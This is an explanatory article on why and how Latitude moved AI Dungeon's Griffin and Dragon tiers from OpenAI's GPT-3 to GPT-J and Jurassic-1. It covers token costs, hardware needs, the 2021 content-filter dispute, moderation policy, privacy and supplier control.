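# Latitude's move of AI Dungeon from OpenAI's models to GPT-J and Jurassic-1

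## AI Dungeon and its reliance on OpenAI before the move

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version at a hackathon in spring 2019, and later founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan to run it. From 2020 the game depended on models from OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3. Around the end of 2021, Latitude replaced them. The free tier, Griffin, moved to GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the paid tier, Dragon, moved to Jurassic-1, from the company AI21 Labs.

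AI Dungeon accepts any command, whereas older text adventures accept only those their programmers foresaw. In a session from the late-2019 version, reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, the player is a wizard in a ruin who decides to "see if I can fly". Nobody at Latitude had written a rule or scene about flying, but in the game's reply the wizard falls straight down, tries again and succeeds.

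The reply comes from a language model, a program trained on text to continue a passage by predicting what comes next. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that a model trained this way learns not only grammar but also which events tend to follow others, for example that a character who gets stabbed might die. The model stores what it has learned as parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Models with more parameters usually produce better text and cost more to run.

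### One turn of play

AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?*, a help page from 2023, describes how the game responds to a player's input. The app first sends the player's line to Latitude's server. The server combines it with the latest part of the story, the facts the player has asked the game to remember, any notes on the world whose keywords have come up, and a short "author's note" to form a block of text called the context.

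A second program then cuts the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a number. The model runs those numbers through its parameters and produces a list of likely next tokens, each with a probability. The software picks one partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how random), and the process repeats until the passage is long enough. The AI server, which runs the model, turns the tokens back into text and sends it to Latitude's server, which trims unfinished sentences, ranks the candidate passages and shows the player the best one. Latitude's server often keeps the others in case the player asks for a retry.

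The model has no record of the adventure outside its context. A conventional game would keep a list of what the player is carrying and who is in the room, but here any fact that drops out of the context is lost to the model. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), put the context limit at roughly the last 1,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 on the 2023 help page. According to AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, instructions and other fixed elements in later versions can take up to 70% of the context, and about half of what remains goes to the story so far.

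Every turn costs money because the model has to process the whole context again, even if the player types only three words. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* explains that a longer context raises the cost of each response, which is why the company limits context length by subscription tier as well as by model. Ownership of the model determines who runs the computers that do this work and on what terms, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were very different in this respect.

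### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The hackathon version used a small release of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and its stories were barely coherent. In November 2019 OpenAI published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2* announcement offered the code and the model's weights, or parameters. GPT-2 is therefore now called an open-weight model, which others can download and run on their own machines, subject to the licence.

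Walton fine-tuned the larger model by training it further on a smaller set of text, interactive stories copied from the website ChooseYourStory.com. He released the result in December 2019 as AI Dungeon 2. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported 100,000 players in the first week.

Players first ran the game through Google Colab, a service that lends out Google's computers, and each new session copied about five gigabytes of model data from one server to another. Google charged Walton's side 30 to 40 cents per copy. Walton told Harris that the charges passed $20,000 within a few days. In a fuller account quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, he said they reached $50,000 in three days, and that a university laboratory covered the bill until it prepared to cut the game off. At those rates, $50,000 would pay for about 125,000 to 170,000 downloads.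 Volunteers avoided the charges by using peer-to-peer file sharing, and the Walton brothers then set up servers to host the model themselves.

Latitude could also look for cheaper servers, since a company that holds a copy of a model can run it with whichever provider charges least. CoreWeave's *AI Dungeon*, a page from a company that rents out graphics processors, puts the saving at 76% of computing costs after Latitude moved there, and quotes Walton saying that the savings let the company keep its free tier. The page is an undated advertisement, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

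OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and OpenAI did not release them, so customers could not run the model themselves. Instead, they paid to use it through an API, an interface that let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. This made GPT-3 a hosted model, meaning that it ran on its supplier's machines and under its supplier's terms.

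In the questions and answers published with the API, OpenAI explained why it was selling access to its models instead of open-sourcing them. Its first reason was that sales would help pay for its research, and another was that it could control misuse. Years later, in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI repeated its 2020 argument that with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, while other customers continued to use the API (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI regarded its ability to adjust access as a safety measure, but it was also a constant business risk for a small company whose only product was text from the model.

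Latitude had good reason to accept its reliance on OpenAI at the time. Walton launched Dragon in July 2020, for paying subscribers only, after several weeks of testing and fine-tuning with OpenAI. He described a story that stayed coherent for hundreds of actions in his announcement on AI Dungeon's blog, and said this was normal for the model. He admitted that the sample he showed might be "slightly cherry picked". Players noticed the difference too, and one veteran told Wired that the jump in creativity was "heavenly".

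OpenAI's terms affected the game from the start. When a player wrote a custom opening, GPT-2 rather than GPT-3 produced the first passage. Walton, writing as nickwalton00, said this was meant to stop people from using the game as a back door to the OpenAI API, which was still open only to selected customers. A subscriber who had paid for Dragon specifically for GPT-3 asked where Latitude had disclosed this. Walton replied that it affected very few requests and agreed to add an explanation.

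### What Griffin ran on

Sources agree that Dragon ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the game, but they conflict on Griffin. Mitchell (2022) labels Griffin GPT-2 and Dragon GPT-3 in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, a scholarly essay on how the two works feel to play. A player's blog post, *GPT-3* (2020), calls the default model of July 2020 a hybrid of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another player pointed to a tweet in which Walton confirmed that the free version had switched to a smaller version of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in several sizes.

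The smaller GPT-3 is the most likely answer, because that account traces back to the person who ran the game, even if only at second hand, and there are plausible explanations for the other two versions. GPT-2 was still writing the first passages for custom openings in July 2020, so a player who noticed it could reasonably describe the game as a hybrid. The old GPT-2 model also stayed available for a while as a separate free option called Classic, ranked below Griffin, and it would be easy to confuse the two. Walton's remark in August 2020 that "Basically the entire game runs on GPT-3" also supports the smaller GPT-3, but less strongly than it seems to, because he was answering a Dragon subscriber and may have meant only Dragon.

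If that reading is right, OpenAI's computers processed almost every turn of AI Dungeon, free or paid, from the summer of 2020 on. Latitude later said that OpenAI was its exclusive provider of language models in early 2021.

### The April 2021 filter

For most of the first year, this dependence placed few limits on Latitude. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters, software that blocks user input or model output that breaks a content rule. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Latitude was an exception. Players could turn off the game's safe mode, and sexual stories involving adults were popular.

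In spring 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to generate sexual content involving minors, and it asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement that, unlike some moderation decisions, this one was not difficult. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," he added.

Latitude gave a different account of how the dispute began in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, published in 2023. It said that it found such stories among those players had published, and then raised the matter with OpenAI itself. Both companies had a reputation to protect. The two versions could both be partly true, since Latitude's concerns published stories and the other concerns text that OpenAI's system detected as players typed it. In both versions, OpenAI prohibited the content. Latitude says it supported the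 prohibition, and the dispute was about how to enforce it.

Latitude says it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence that are ordinary in adventure games. It chose to build its own. "The risk of getting shut down was real," the AI Dungeon account adds. By early May, however, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filters.

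Latitude switched on a test version of its own filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players, and explained the change in a blog post the next day. According to Utah Business, players saw a message that the AI did not know what to say, and guessed at the cause. Harmless text triggered the filter, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it blocked a story in which a mother hugged her children goodbye before work. Because the first version also banned people automatically, some players lost their accounts despite doing nothing wrong.

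Players were angriest that staff would read private stories. Latitude said that a moderator who opened a wrongly flagged story would stop reading, but that if the flag was correct, staff might look through the player's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". This was weak reassurance, because a security researcher had just shown that a flaw in the game exposed every player's stories, and 31% of a sample of 188,000 adventures contained words suggesting explicit sexual content. Latitude fixed the flaw. It later said that OpenAI's rules had required it to review stories by hand, and conceded that players were right to call the practice an invasion of privacy.

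Players had complained since the game's early months that it sometimes produced prohibited content unprompted. Members of the community then found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. The company admitted that it should have screened the data better, removed the offending text and trained a new model. In the AI Dungeon account, Latitude adds that the problem continued after the retraining because OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data, and that some players were banned for passages the model had written. The claim about OpenAI's model comes from a former customer with a grievance, but it is plausible because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on enormous amounts of text from the open web. Latitude was still responsible for its unscreened stories and its silence towards players, although OpenAI had set the short deadline.

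The reaction was fast and damaging. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 by the time Utah Business wrote about it about three weeks later. A rival called NovelAI attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days, before it had a product to show. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-source model outside OpenAI's control, so Latitude's customers could see that a story game did not have to be subject to OpenAI's terms.

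Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. That month, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it agreed with OpenAI that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would no longer stop the game and would instead go to one of Latitude's own models.

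## How Griffin moved to GPT-J and Dragon to Jurassic-1

Under the August 2021 agreement, requests caught by OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own models. This was Latitude's first step away from OpenAI, although its immediate purpose was to stop wrongful blocking. In the update that Techdirt quotes, Latitude promised play "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". However, Latitude's models took longer to reply.

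An adventure could now switch between two companies' models from one turn to the next, because the context is plain text, which any model can continue. For the same reason, Latitude could later change the model behind Griffin or Dragon without converting saved adventures. The fine-tuning did not carry over because it changes one particular model's parameters, so Latitude had to do it again for each replacement. Latitude did not name its own models in the quoted passage. They may have been descendants of the old GPT-2 version or an early trial of GPT-J, which had come out two months before.

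### The order and dates of the switch

The best evidence for what came next is an archived roadmap of Latitude's recent and planned changes to the game. It lists "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)" among the changes of the past few months, while a "Dragon-BETA for Gold subscribers" and the launch of a new Dragon model are still planned. The free tier therefore moved before the paid tier.

Latitude did not say in the roadmap which model would power the new Dragon. *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), a customer story on the blog of the supplier, AI21 Labs, identifies it as Jurassic-1. Latitude booked a call with AI21 just after the model's launch, and AI21 set up a prototype. After some experiments, Latitude offered the result to players as an early test version (alpha).

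The archived copy of the roadmap is undated, so its timing has to be inferred. Latitude must have written it after June 2021, when GPT-J came out. Its remark that this had been "a rollercoaster of a year" suggests the end of 2021, though it could also mean the twelve months since the April filter. In December 2021 Latitude launched Voyage, a platform for other AI games, which The Verge covered in *AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform* (2021). The roadmap has no entry for Voyage, which weakly suggests that it predates the launch.

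Latitude's 2022 help page *What is Griffin?* confirms that Griffin was running on GPT-J by then. Dragon's first version on Jurassic-1 most likely ran before May 2022, when AI21 released the smaller model that later replaced it. A fair estimate for the whole switch is around the end of 2021, but the handover may have taken months. In its 2023 account, AI Dungeon wrote only that it had "changed primary AI providers", which is consistent with a period of using both suppliers.

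### GPT-J, the new Griffin

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J on 9 June 2021 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run the model, change it and build commercial products on it. The model has 6.05 billion parameters, according to *GPT-J 6B*, the description EleutherAI published with the weights. EleutherAI trained it on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, its public collection of roughly 800 gigabytes of text, including web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Training took about five weeks on Google's chips, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), and Google donated the computing time.

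GPT-J accepts up to 2,048 tokens at once, as GPT-3 did, and divides text into tokens in the same way. Software that trimmed a story to fit GPT-3 would therefore have made it fit GPT-J too.

EleutherAI compared GPT-J with Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold through its API. GPT-J correctly guessed the last word of a passage 69.7% of the time, and Curie 69.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, Curie scored 68.5% and GPT-J 66.1%. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, scored 75% and 78% on the same tests. EleutherAI cautions that the training data of all these models may contain some of the test questions, so small gaps mean little. The size of the GPT-3 model behind the old Griffin is uncertain. If it was close to Curie's, the switch gave free players a model with nearly the same general ability.

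EleutherAI also warned against deploying GPT-J for public use without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and said it had not tuned the model for genre prose. Latitude did that tuning itself. The game had traditionally addressed the player as "you", but Latitude's roadmap mentions adding more third-person stories to the fine-tuning text, with further experiments to follow.

Unsafe training text was still a problem. The Pile contains profanity and lewd language, and EleutherAI says offensive output may appear without warning. Latitude had complained about unsafe data in OpenAI's underlying model, and the same complaint applied to GPT-J. Outsiders could at least inspect the Pile, whereas OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training set.

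### Jurassic-1, the new Dragon

Jurassic-1 was a hosted model, like GPT-3. AI21 Labs lists press coverage of the model's launch from 11 August 2021, so it became available in the same month as the rerouting agreement. The company opened its service to anyone who signed up, as it announced in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. The larger of its two models, Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3's 175 billion.

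Customers could also train a custom version of Jurassic-1 on as few as 50 to 100 examples, and AI21 would host that version for that customer alone. This suited AI Dungeon, which depended on fine-tuning, although 50 examples was only the minimum to get started and a good storytelling model may need more.

In a forum thread titled *New GPT-3 competitor*, one commenter argued that public access to AI21's model mattered more than anything in its design, because other organisations had already matched GPT-3 but outsiders could not meaningfully use their models. The commenter expected AI21 to gain customers whom OpenAI's restrictions had driven away, and Latitude fits that description well.

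Jurassic-1's main technical difference from GPT-3 was its vocabulary, the set of tokens from which a model builds text. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens, while Jurassic-1 had about 250,000, including full names and whole phrases such as "Tony Stark" and "ever so slightly". Jurassic-1 could therefore use a single token for a phrase that required several in GPT-3. *Jurassic-1*, AI21's technical paper on the models (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), reports that Jurassic-1 needed 28% fewer tokens on average across several kinds of English text.

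The gain was larger for books, the category closest to what AI Dungeon produces. GPT-3 used 0.253 tokens per byte (roughly, per character) of book text, and Jurassic-1 used 0.172. A context of 2,048 tokens would hold about 8,100 characters of book text with GPT-3 and about 11,900 with Jurassic-1, or 47% more. This could have given AI Dungeon players a longer memory without using more tokens, depending on how much context Latitude chose to send.

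Fewer tokens also mean faster replies. Lieber and colleagues estimate that the vocabulary alone let the model process text up to 1.4 times as fast. They also gave Jumbo 76 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and made each layer wider. Layers have to run one after another, but much of the work inside a layer can run at the same time, so a shallower, wider model uses the hardware more efficiently. AI21 estimated that both changes together made the model nearly 1.8 times as fast.

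The two models were about equal in ability. Jumbo and Davinci both averaged 66.7% across ten tests without worked examples, and both scored 83.1% on StoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a short story. Lieber and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted existing text, including books. Jumbo did much better on Project Gutenberg's older books, and GPT-3 did slightly better on Books3, another book collection. AI21 was testing its own product, but it published the test code and reported the cases where its model did worse. None of these tests measures how well a model handles a story of several hundred turns, which Walton had praised the GPT-3 Dragon for.

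### Memory, speed and price

A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the processors that run it. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so every billion parameters take two gigabytes. The largest graphics processors of 2021 had 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (Griffin) | 6 billion | 12 GB | 1 |
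| Jurassic-1 Grande (later Dragon) | 17 billion | 34 GB | 1 |
| GPT-3 (old Dragon) | 175 billion | 350 GB | 5 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (first new Dragon) | 178 billion | 356 GB | 5 |

These are minimums, because the processors also need memory for the context and intermediate results. InfoQ reported that Aran Komatsuzaki, one of GPT-J's developers, gave a matching figure of "a bit more than 12GB" when a user asked about hardware. He said fine-tuning requires considerably more.

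Memory affects speed because a model writes one token at a time, and the processors must read all its parameters for each one. A processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, about the rate of the best cards of 2021, would spend about 0.6 seconds reading GPT-J's parameters for a 100-token reply and about 1.7 seconds reading Grande's. Jumbo's would take about 3.6 seconds even with five processors sharing the work. Real replies take longer because these figures leave out calculation, traffic between processors and queueing.

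The price depends on how long the hardware is busy. In the same example, one Jumbo reply occupies five processors for 3.6 seconds each, or about 18 processor-seconds, compared with 1.7 for Grande and 0.6 for GPT-J. Operators reduce the cost by serving many players in one pass through the parameters, but a large model still costs far more than a small one. Latitude justifies the subscription by citing the "billions of calculations" behind every word in *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?*.

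The two tiers could go to such different suppliers because their models needed different amounts of hardware. A small company could rent single processors for GPT-J and add more as its audience grew, but a model of Jumbo's size needed groups of at least five linked processors running around the clock. Replacing GPT-3 with Jumbo saved no memory, because the two models were practically the same size.

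### From Jumbo to Grande

Dragon did not stay on Jumbo for long. On 2 May 2022, AI21 Labs released J1-Grande, a 17-billion-parameter model, after a few weeks of quiet trials with customers (*Introducing J1-Grande!*, 2022). The company advertised replies twice as fast as Jumbo's at one-third of the cost. Grande has less than a tenth of Jumbo's parameters, so the gains in speed and price were smaller than the reduction in size.

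According to the customer story from December 2022, AI21's staff ran several experiments, concluded that AI Dungeon did not need a model with 178 billion parameters, and helped Latitude move to Grande. The change therefore took place between spring and December 2022. By 2023, according to Latitude's *What is Dragon?*, Dragon was using Jurassic-2 Mid, a newer AI21 model that also had 17 billion parameters.

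Latitude spent part of the saving on a feature named Hydra, in which the model writes several replies to the same input and the software shows the player the one it ranks highest. The replies differ because each token is partly a random choice, so the software can discard weak ones. Generating them together costs less than making separate requests, because they share one context, which the server can process once. Even if each reply were charged in full, three from Grande would have cost no more than one from Jumbo, provided AI21's advertised ratio held for Latitude's contract. Extra replies do not help if every candidate contradicts an earlier event or if the software favours the wrong one.

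In its customer story, AI21 Labs claims that Grande gave better quality than small models such as GPT-J and GPT-3 Curie. This is plausible, since Grande had nearly three times as many parameters as either, but the story is marketing and contains no test data. AI21 also writes that Latitude used Hydra to reach quality "similar to that of larger models". In the May announcement, however, AI21 said that a great majority of users already found Grande comparable to Jumbo. If single replies had been as good as Jumbo's, Latitude would have had less need of Hydra. Dragon probably lost some quality with the smaller model and recovered at least part of it by choosing among several replies.

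### Quality as players met it

On its 2022 help page, Latitude described the new Griffin as one of the fastest models in the game but also one of the more unexpected, and said that it might need more retries or editing. It presented some of this as a benefit, since odd turns can make an adventure more interesting. It also said that Griffin's small size allowed more context with each request, which helps in long stories. But Latitude reserved the larger memory for paying users, so free players lacked the feature that did most to make up for Griffin's erratic output.

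*AI Dungeon Offers Exciting, Unique and Unlimited Text Adventuring Through Steam*, a Game Industry News review of the $30 Steam edition, describes Griffin as generally considered the least intelligent of the game's three models, which also include Dragon and the newer Wyvern. Buyers of that edition got unlimited play, but only with Griffin unless they also subscribed.

In *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling*, a Game Industry News review of the 2024 edition, John Breeden II recalled that Griffin repeated itself, lapsed into nonsense and never really improved. He found Dragon the best of the three models and said it got better over the years, but it sometimes took 15 or 20 seconds to answer, and he thought it was better suited to writing a book than to exploring a dungeon. He does not say when he timed those replies, so the delay could have come from Jumbo, Grande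 or Hydra's extra work.

By the time Breeden first reviewed the game, a couple of years before 2024, at least Griffin had probably already changed models. His account is good evidence that the new Dragon was better than the new Griffin, but it doesn't show whether either was better or worse than its earlier GPT-3 version. The benchmark scores are roughly equal within each pair of models, but they come from general-purpose versions without Latitude's fine-tuning.

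## Latitude's reasons: cost, content rules and control

Benchmarks don't suggest that Latitude changed models to get better text, and the people involved gave other reasons. Nick Walton talked about cost to CNBC in March 2023. AI21 Labs, a rival of OpenAI, named OpenAI's content rules first and cost second in a December 2022 customer story advertising its own service. Latitude's 2023 account of the filter dispute, written to regain the trust of players who blamed the company, focuses on content rules and Latitude's dependence on one supplier. These accounts all came about a year or more after the switch, when everyone involved had an interest in presenting it as a good decision.

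### Cost

Walton told CNBC that at the peak in 2021, Latitude was paying nearly $200,000 a month to OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. After the switch, it paid under $100,000 a month. These figures do not show how much cheaper AI21's model was than OpenAI's.

The first figure combines two suppliers, so some of the later fall could have come from server costs alone. CoreWeave's *AI Dungeon* page claims a 76% saving on these, which it attributes partly to starting extra machines within 45 seconds, so that Latitude paid for fewer idle ones. If half of the $200,000 went to Amazon, that saving would have cut the bill by $76,000 without any change in the price of a model. But Latitude may have moved to CoreWeave before the 2021 peak, in which case that saving explains none of the later fall.

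Changes in usage may also have affected Latitude's bills. Some players left after the April 2021 filter, which would have reduced the number of turns, and Latitude may have changed how much free play it offered. Griffin moved to GPT-J, which has no licence fee, and Dragon had moved from Jumbo to the much cheaper Grande by the time Walton spoke to CNBC. If his lower figure describes the bills of early 2023, part of the saving came from using a smaller model. AI21 Labs attributes the savings to the move to Grande and does not claim that Jumbo was cheaper than GPT-3. It also says Latitude wanted a supplier with "customizable pricing", so the two companies may have agreed on a special rate.

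Public price lists give some idea of the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* reports that until September 2022 OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and $0.006 for Curie. A customer who queried a bill in the forum thread *Billing not the same as calculated (far less)* understood the Davinci price to cover the prompt as well as the reply. Charging for the prompt makes AI Dungeon expensive to run, because the game sends a long stretch of story with every turn and gets a short passage back.

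With a context of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 100, one turn would have cost 6.6 cents on Davinci and about two-thirds of a cent on Curie. At those rates, $200,000 would have bought about 3 million Davinci turns or 30 million Curie turns. Moving players from Dragon to Griffin could therefore have cut the bill sharply without changing supplier. Latitude's actual rates are unknown. It used fine-tuned models, which OpenAI left out of the September 2022 price cut, and it may have negotiated its own contract.

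AI21's price list from late 2021 is not readily available, and AI21 Labs' *Terms of Service* (2023) treat each customer's fees as confidential. However, Riku, a company that built tools on several suppliers' models, wrote in its undated guide *AI21* that AI21 billed only for output tokens. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the fees for popular hosted models, including Jumbo, and found that suppliers structured their prices differently and that fees could differ by a factor of 100.

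If Riku's description applied in late 2021, AI21 would have billed only about 68 tokens for a turn on which OpenAI billed 1,100. The 68 is a reply of 100 GPT-3 tokens converted to Jurassic-1 tokens, using the figures for book text in AI21's technical paper. Jumbo would then have been cheaper than Davinci at any price below about 97 cents per 1,000 tokens, or 16 times Davinci's rate. Cost is therefore a believable reason for moving Dragon, though nobody has published the two prices that Latitude compared.

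### Content rules

In its 2023 account, AI Dungeon wrote that OpenAI "chose to change their content policy" to prohibit sexual content involving minors, and that Latitude agreed with the decision and still banned such content itself. Latitude therefore did not leave OpenAI to allow this material, but the companies did disagree about other content. During the April 2021 dispute, Latitude promised to keep supporting "consensual adult content, violence, and profanity", as quoted in TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored*. Latitude later said that OpenAI's filters would have blocked both sex and fantasy violence.

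AI21 Labs put the complaint more strongly, writing that OpenAI had a "policy of non-violence" that restricted "quests, swords, and fights". The Latitude employee it quotes, product head Ryan Seamons, said only that the company wanted a partner who "understands the nuances of the creative use case".

OpenAI's written rules do not support the charge about swords. OpenAI (2021) published a list of prohibited content on 18 November 2021, when it removed the waiting list for GPT-3. The rule on violence banned content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or celebrates suffering, so an ordinary fight with a dragon would have been acceptable. The rule on self-harm was stricter and banned any depiction of it, which could have applied to a tragic scene in a story. OpenAI banned all adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, though it intended to allow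 more as its filters improved. Customers also had to avoid "allowing others to knowingly generate" prohibited text, so Latitude would have been responsible for what its players wrote.

Those rules came seven months after the filter dispute. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* dates the "Content guidelines" section to 15 November 2021, and until then the document was called "Use case guidelines". Latitude complained about the filters, and a filter can be stricter than the rule it enforces. Software that scores text for violence may block a battle scene because it cannot detect whether the scene glorifies killing. Latitude could therefore have described the spring 2021 filters accurately, even though AI21's description of the policy is exaggerated.

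AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines* contain a similar rule on violence, prohibiting the "glorification of violent events", but they are undated and may be later than the move. The written rules differ most clearly on sex between adults, which AI21's customer story does not mention.

| Content | OpenAI, November 2021 | AI21 Labs, undated | Latitude, private play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | No promoting or glorifying it | No glorifying violent events or inciting violence | Allowed |
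| Sex between adults | Banned | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Sexual content involving minors | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Enforcement of the content rules probably mattered more to Latitude than their wording. According to Riku's guide, AI21's models had no filter, which would have left Latitude to block prohibited text in its own way. AI21 still required apps with more than 100 monthly users to provide a way to report harmful text, and it required every prompt to include at least 60 characters written by the developer. A game could easily meet both requirements.

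The August 2021 rerouting agreement eased the content dispute before the switch, but rerouted replies were slower. Three months later, OpenAI banned adult content, which conflicted directly with Latitude's promise to players. Content rules were therefore a credible reason for Latitude to leave, though the evidence is stronger for the rules on sexual content than for those on violence.

### The Walls Approach and private stories

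In a 2022 blog post, Latitude announced the Walls Approach to replace its 2021 system. The policy automatically blocks a narrow class of content, and staff do not read private stories to enforce it. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* (2024), the game generates several possible replies to each input, and a filter checks them for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If one reply fails, the player can receive another that passed. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining the problem and suggesting ways to continue. Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban the player, and no employee reviews the case.

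Generating several replies makes a mistaken block less disruptive because the player may never notice it. A bad passage can still spoil a turn under the Walls Approach, but removing the penalties ended wrongful bans for text the model had written. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's case study complained that players were banned automatically for sending such text back to the model on the next turn.

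Published stories must follow Latitude's community guidelines, and an automatic check gives scenarios an age rating before publication. Players who disagree with a rating can ask for a person to review it. Latitude says private stories are exempt from the guidelines, but the ban on the sexual exploitation of children still applies. However, Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* (2023) describes a filter on private stories for anything that may break the community guidelines. Latitude's *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* (2024) also gives the narrower rule, listing only the sexual exploitation of children as banned.

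In an April 2021 blog post quoted by Vice, Latitude said it reviewed flagged content to improve its model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It ended manual moderation that August, a substantial change for privacy. OpenAI was still a supplier then, so the move to new models did not cause the change. Latitude attributes the manual reviews to OpenAI's requirements, so its new arrangement with OpenAI that month probably allowed it to stop them.

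As of 2026, Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* stated that staff read a player's inputs only with permission, for support, or when the player sends feedback that includes the current prompt. Latitude also encrypts stories, which protects the stored copies if someone breaks into the database. But it has to decrypt the relevant parts and pass them to the model on each turn, because a language model cannot process encrypted text.

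With a hosted model, the text the game sends to the model goes to another company. The standard terms that AI21 Labs published in August 2023, well after the move, let it use text sent through its service to improve that service, with no time limit. Latitude says it became "much more stringent with data privacy" in dealing with its technology partners, so its contract may have been stricter, but neither company has published it. Around the time of the switch, Latitude was also planning a viewer that would show players exactly what text the game sent to the model.

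Later, Latitude began sending the models' replies to an outside company, Hive, for a safety score. The score supports settings that players choose, from Safe (roughly a PG film) to Mature (roughly an R film). Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* says that Hive deletes the text immediately after scoring it and does not use it for training. Players are therefore trusting Latitude's suppliers as well as Latitude, even though no employee is reading along.

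### Control over the models

Seamons told AI21 that other tools Latitude had tried were "demanding and daunting with direct orders and no problem-solving". He did not name OpenAI, but the remark is consistent with Latitude's having had to build a filter at short notice or risk losing its only supplier. GPT-J removed that risk for Griffin. Jurassic-1 gave Dragon, the paid tier, a supplier Latitude preferred, but Latitude still needed that supplier's permission to run it.

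| Question | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the parameters? | OpenAI | AI21 Labs | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can run Latitude's fine-tuned version? | OpenAI | AI21 Labs | Latitude, on suitable hardware |
| Whose content rules apply? | OpenAI's and Latitude's | AI21's and Latitude's | Latitude's |
| Can the model's supplier cut off access? | Yes | Yes | No |

AI21's process at launch also resembled OpenAI's in some respects. A customer with a large audience needed a custom model, and AI21 Labs announced in August 2021 that it reviewed every request for one by hand. Its undated guidelines are more relaxed. Customers can go live without further approval, but AI21 reserves the right to suspend anyone it believes has broken the rules. OpenAI loosened its own process too, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications.

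Under the 2023 terms, AI21 could change the agreement on seven days' notice and monitor how customers used its hosted service. Customers could not copy the models or try to extract their parameters. A model trained on a customer's data counted as part of AI21's service, although the customer still owned the data. If the same terms applied to Latitude, it could have taken its adventure stories to another supplier but would have had to leave the fine-tuned Dragon model behind.

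Latitude had little alternative if it wanted a model of that size. PC Gamer's *This is the most demanding PC game in terms of GPU power* (2022) put the graphics cards needed for the game's most powerful model at about $150,000. That is less than one month of the 2021 peak bill, although one set of cards can serve only a limited number of players at once. Getting the parameters was harder than buying the cards. The open models in The Decoder's list of GPT-3 competitors all date from 2022, including BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and came out that July. By then AI21 had released Grande, and Latitude was moving towards smaller models.

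In 2023 Latitude said that AI Dungeon's architecture was "no longer dependent on a single AI provider". This was a fair description of the game as a whole, though not of Dragon, which many subscribers were paying for and which would have stopped working if AI21 had withdrawn Jurassic-1. Griffin could have kept running, and Latitude could have offered subscribers another model while it fine-tuned a replacement. Having several suppliers also allowed Latitude to bring back OpenAI's models later without making the whole game depend on them.

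NovelAI, a rival that launched in June 2021, used open models rather than a hosted supplier's, so it could allow adult fiction that OpenAI prohibited for its customers. It still had to obey the law, and any company that rents servers depends on their owner.

Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving minors and made no exception for Griffin, even though GPT-J's licence would have let it choose its own filter. Some players went further than NovelAI's customers and used KoboldAI, a free program that can run open models on a home computer. When players run a model this way, no game company handles their stories or decides what to block.

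## AI Dungeon's later open-weight models

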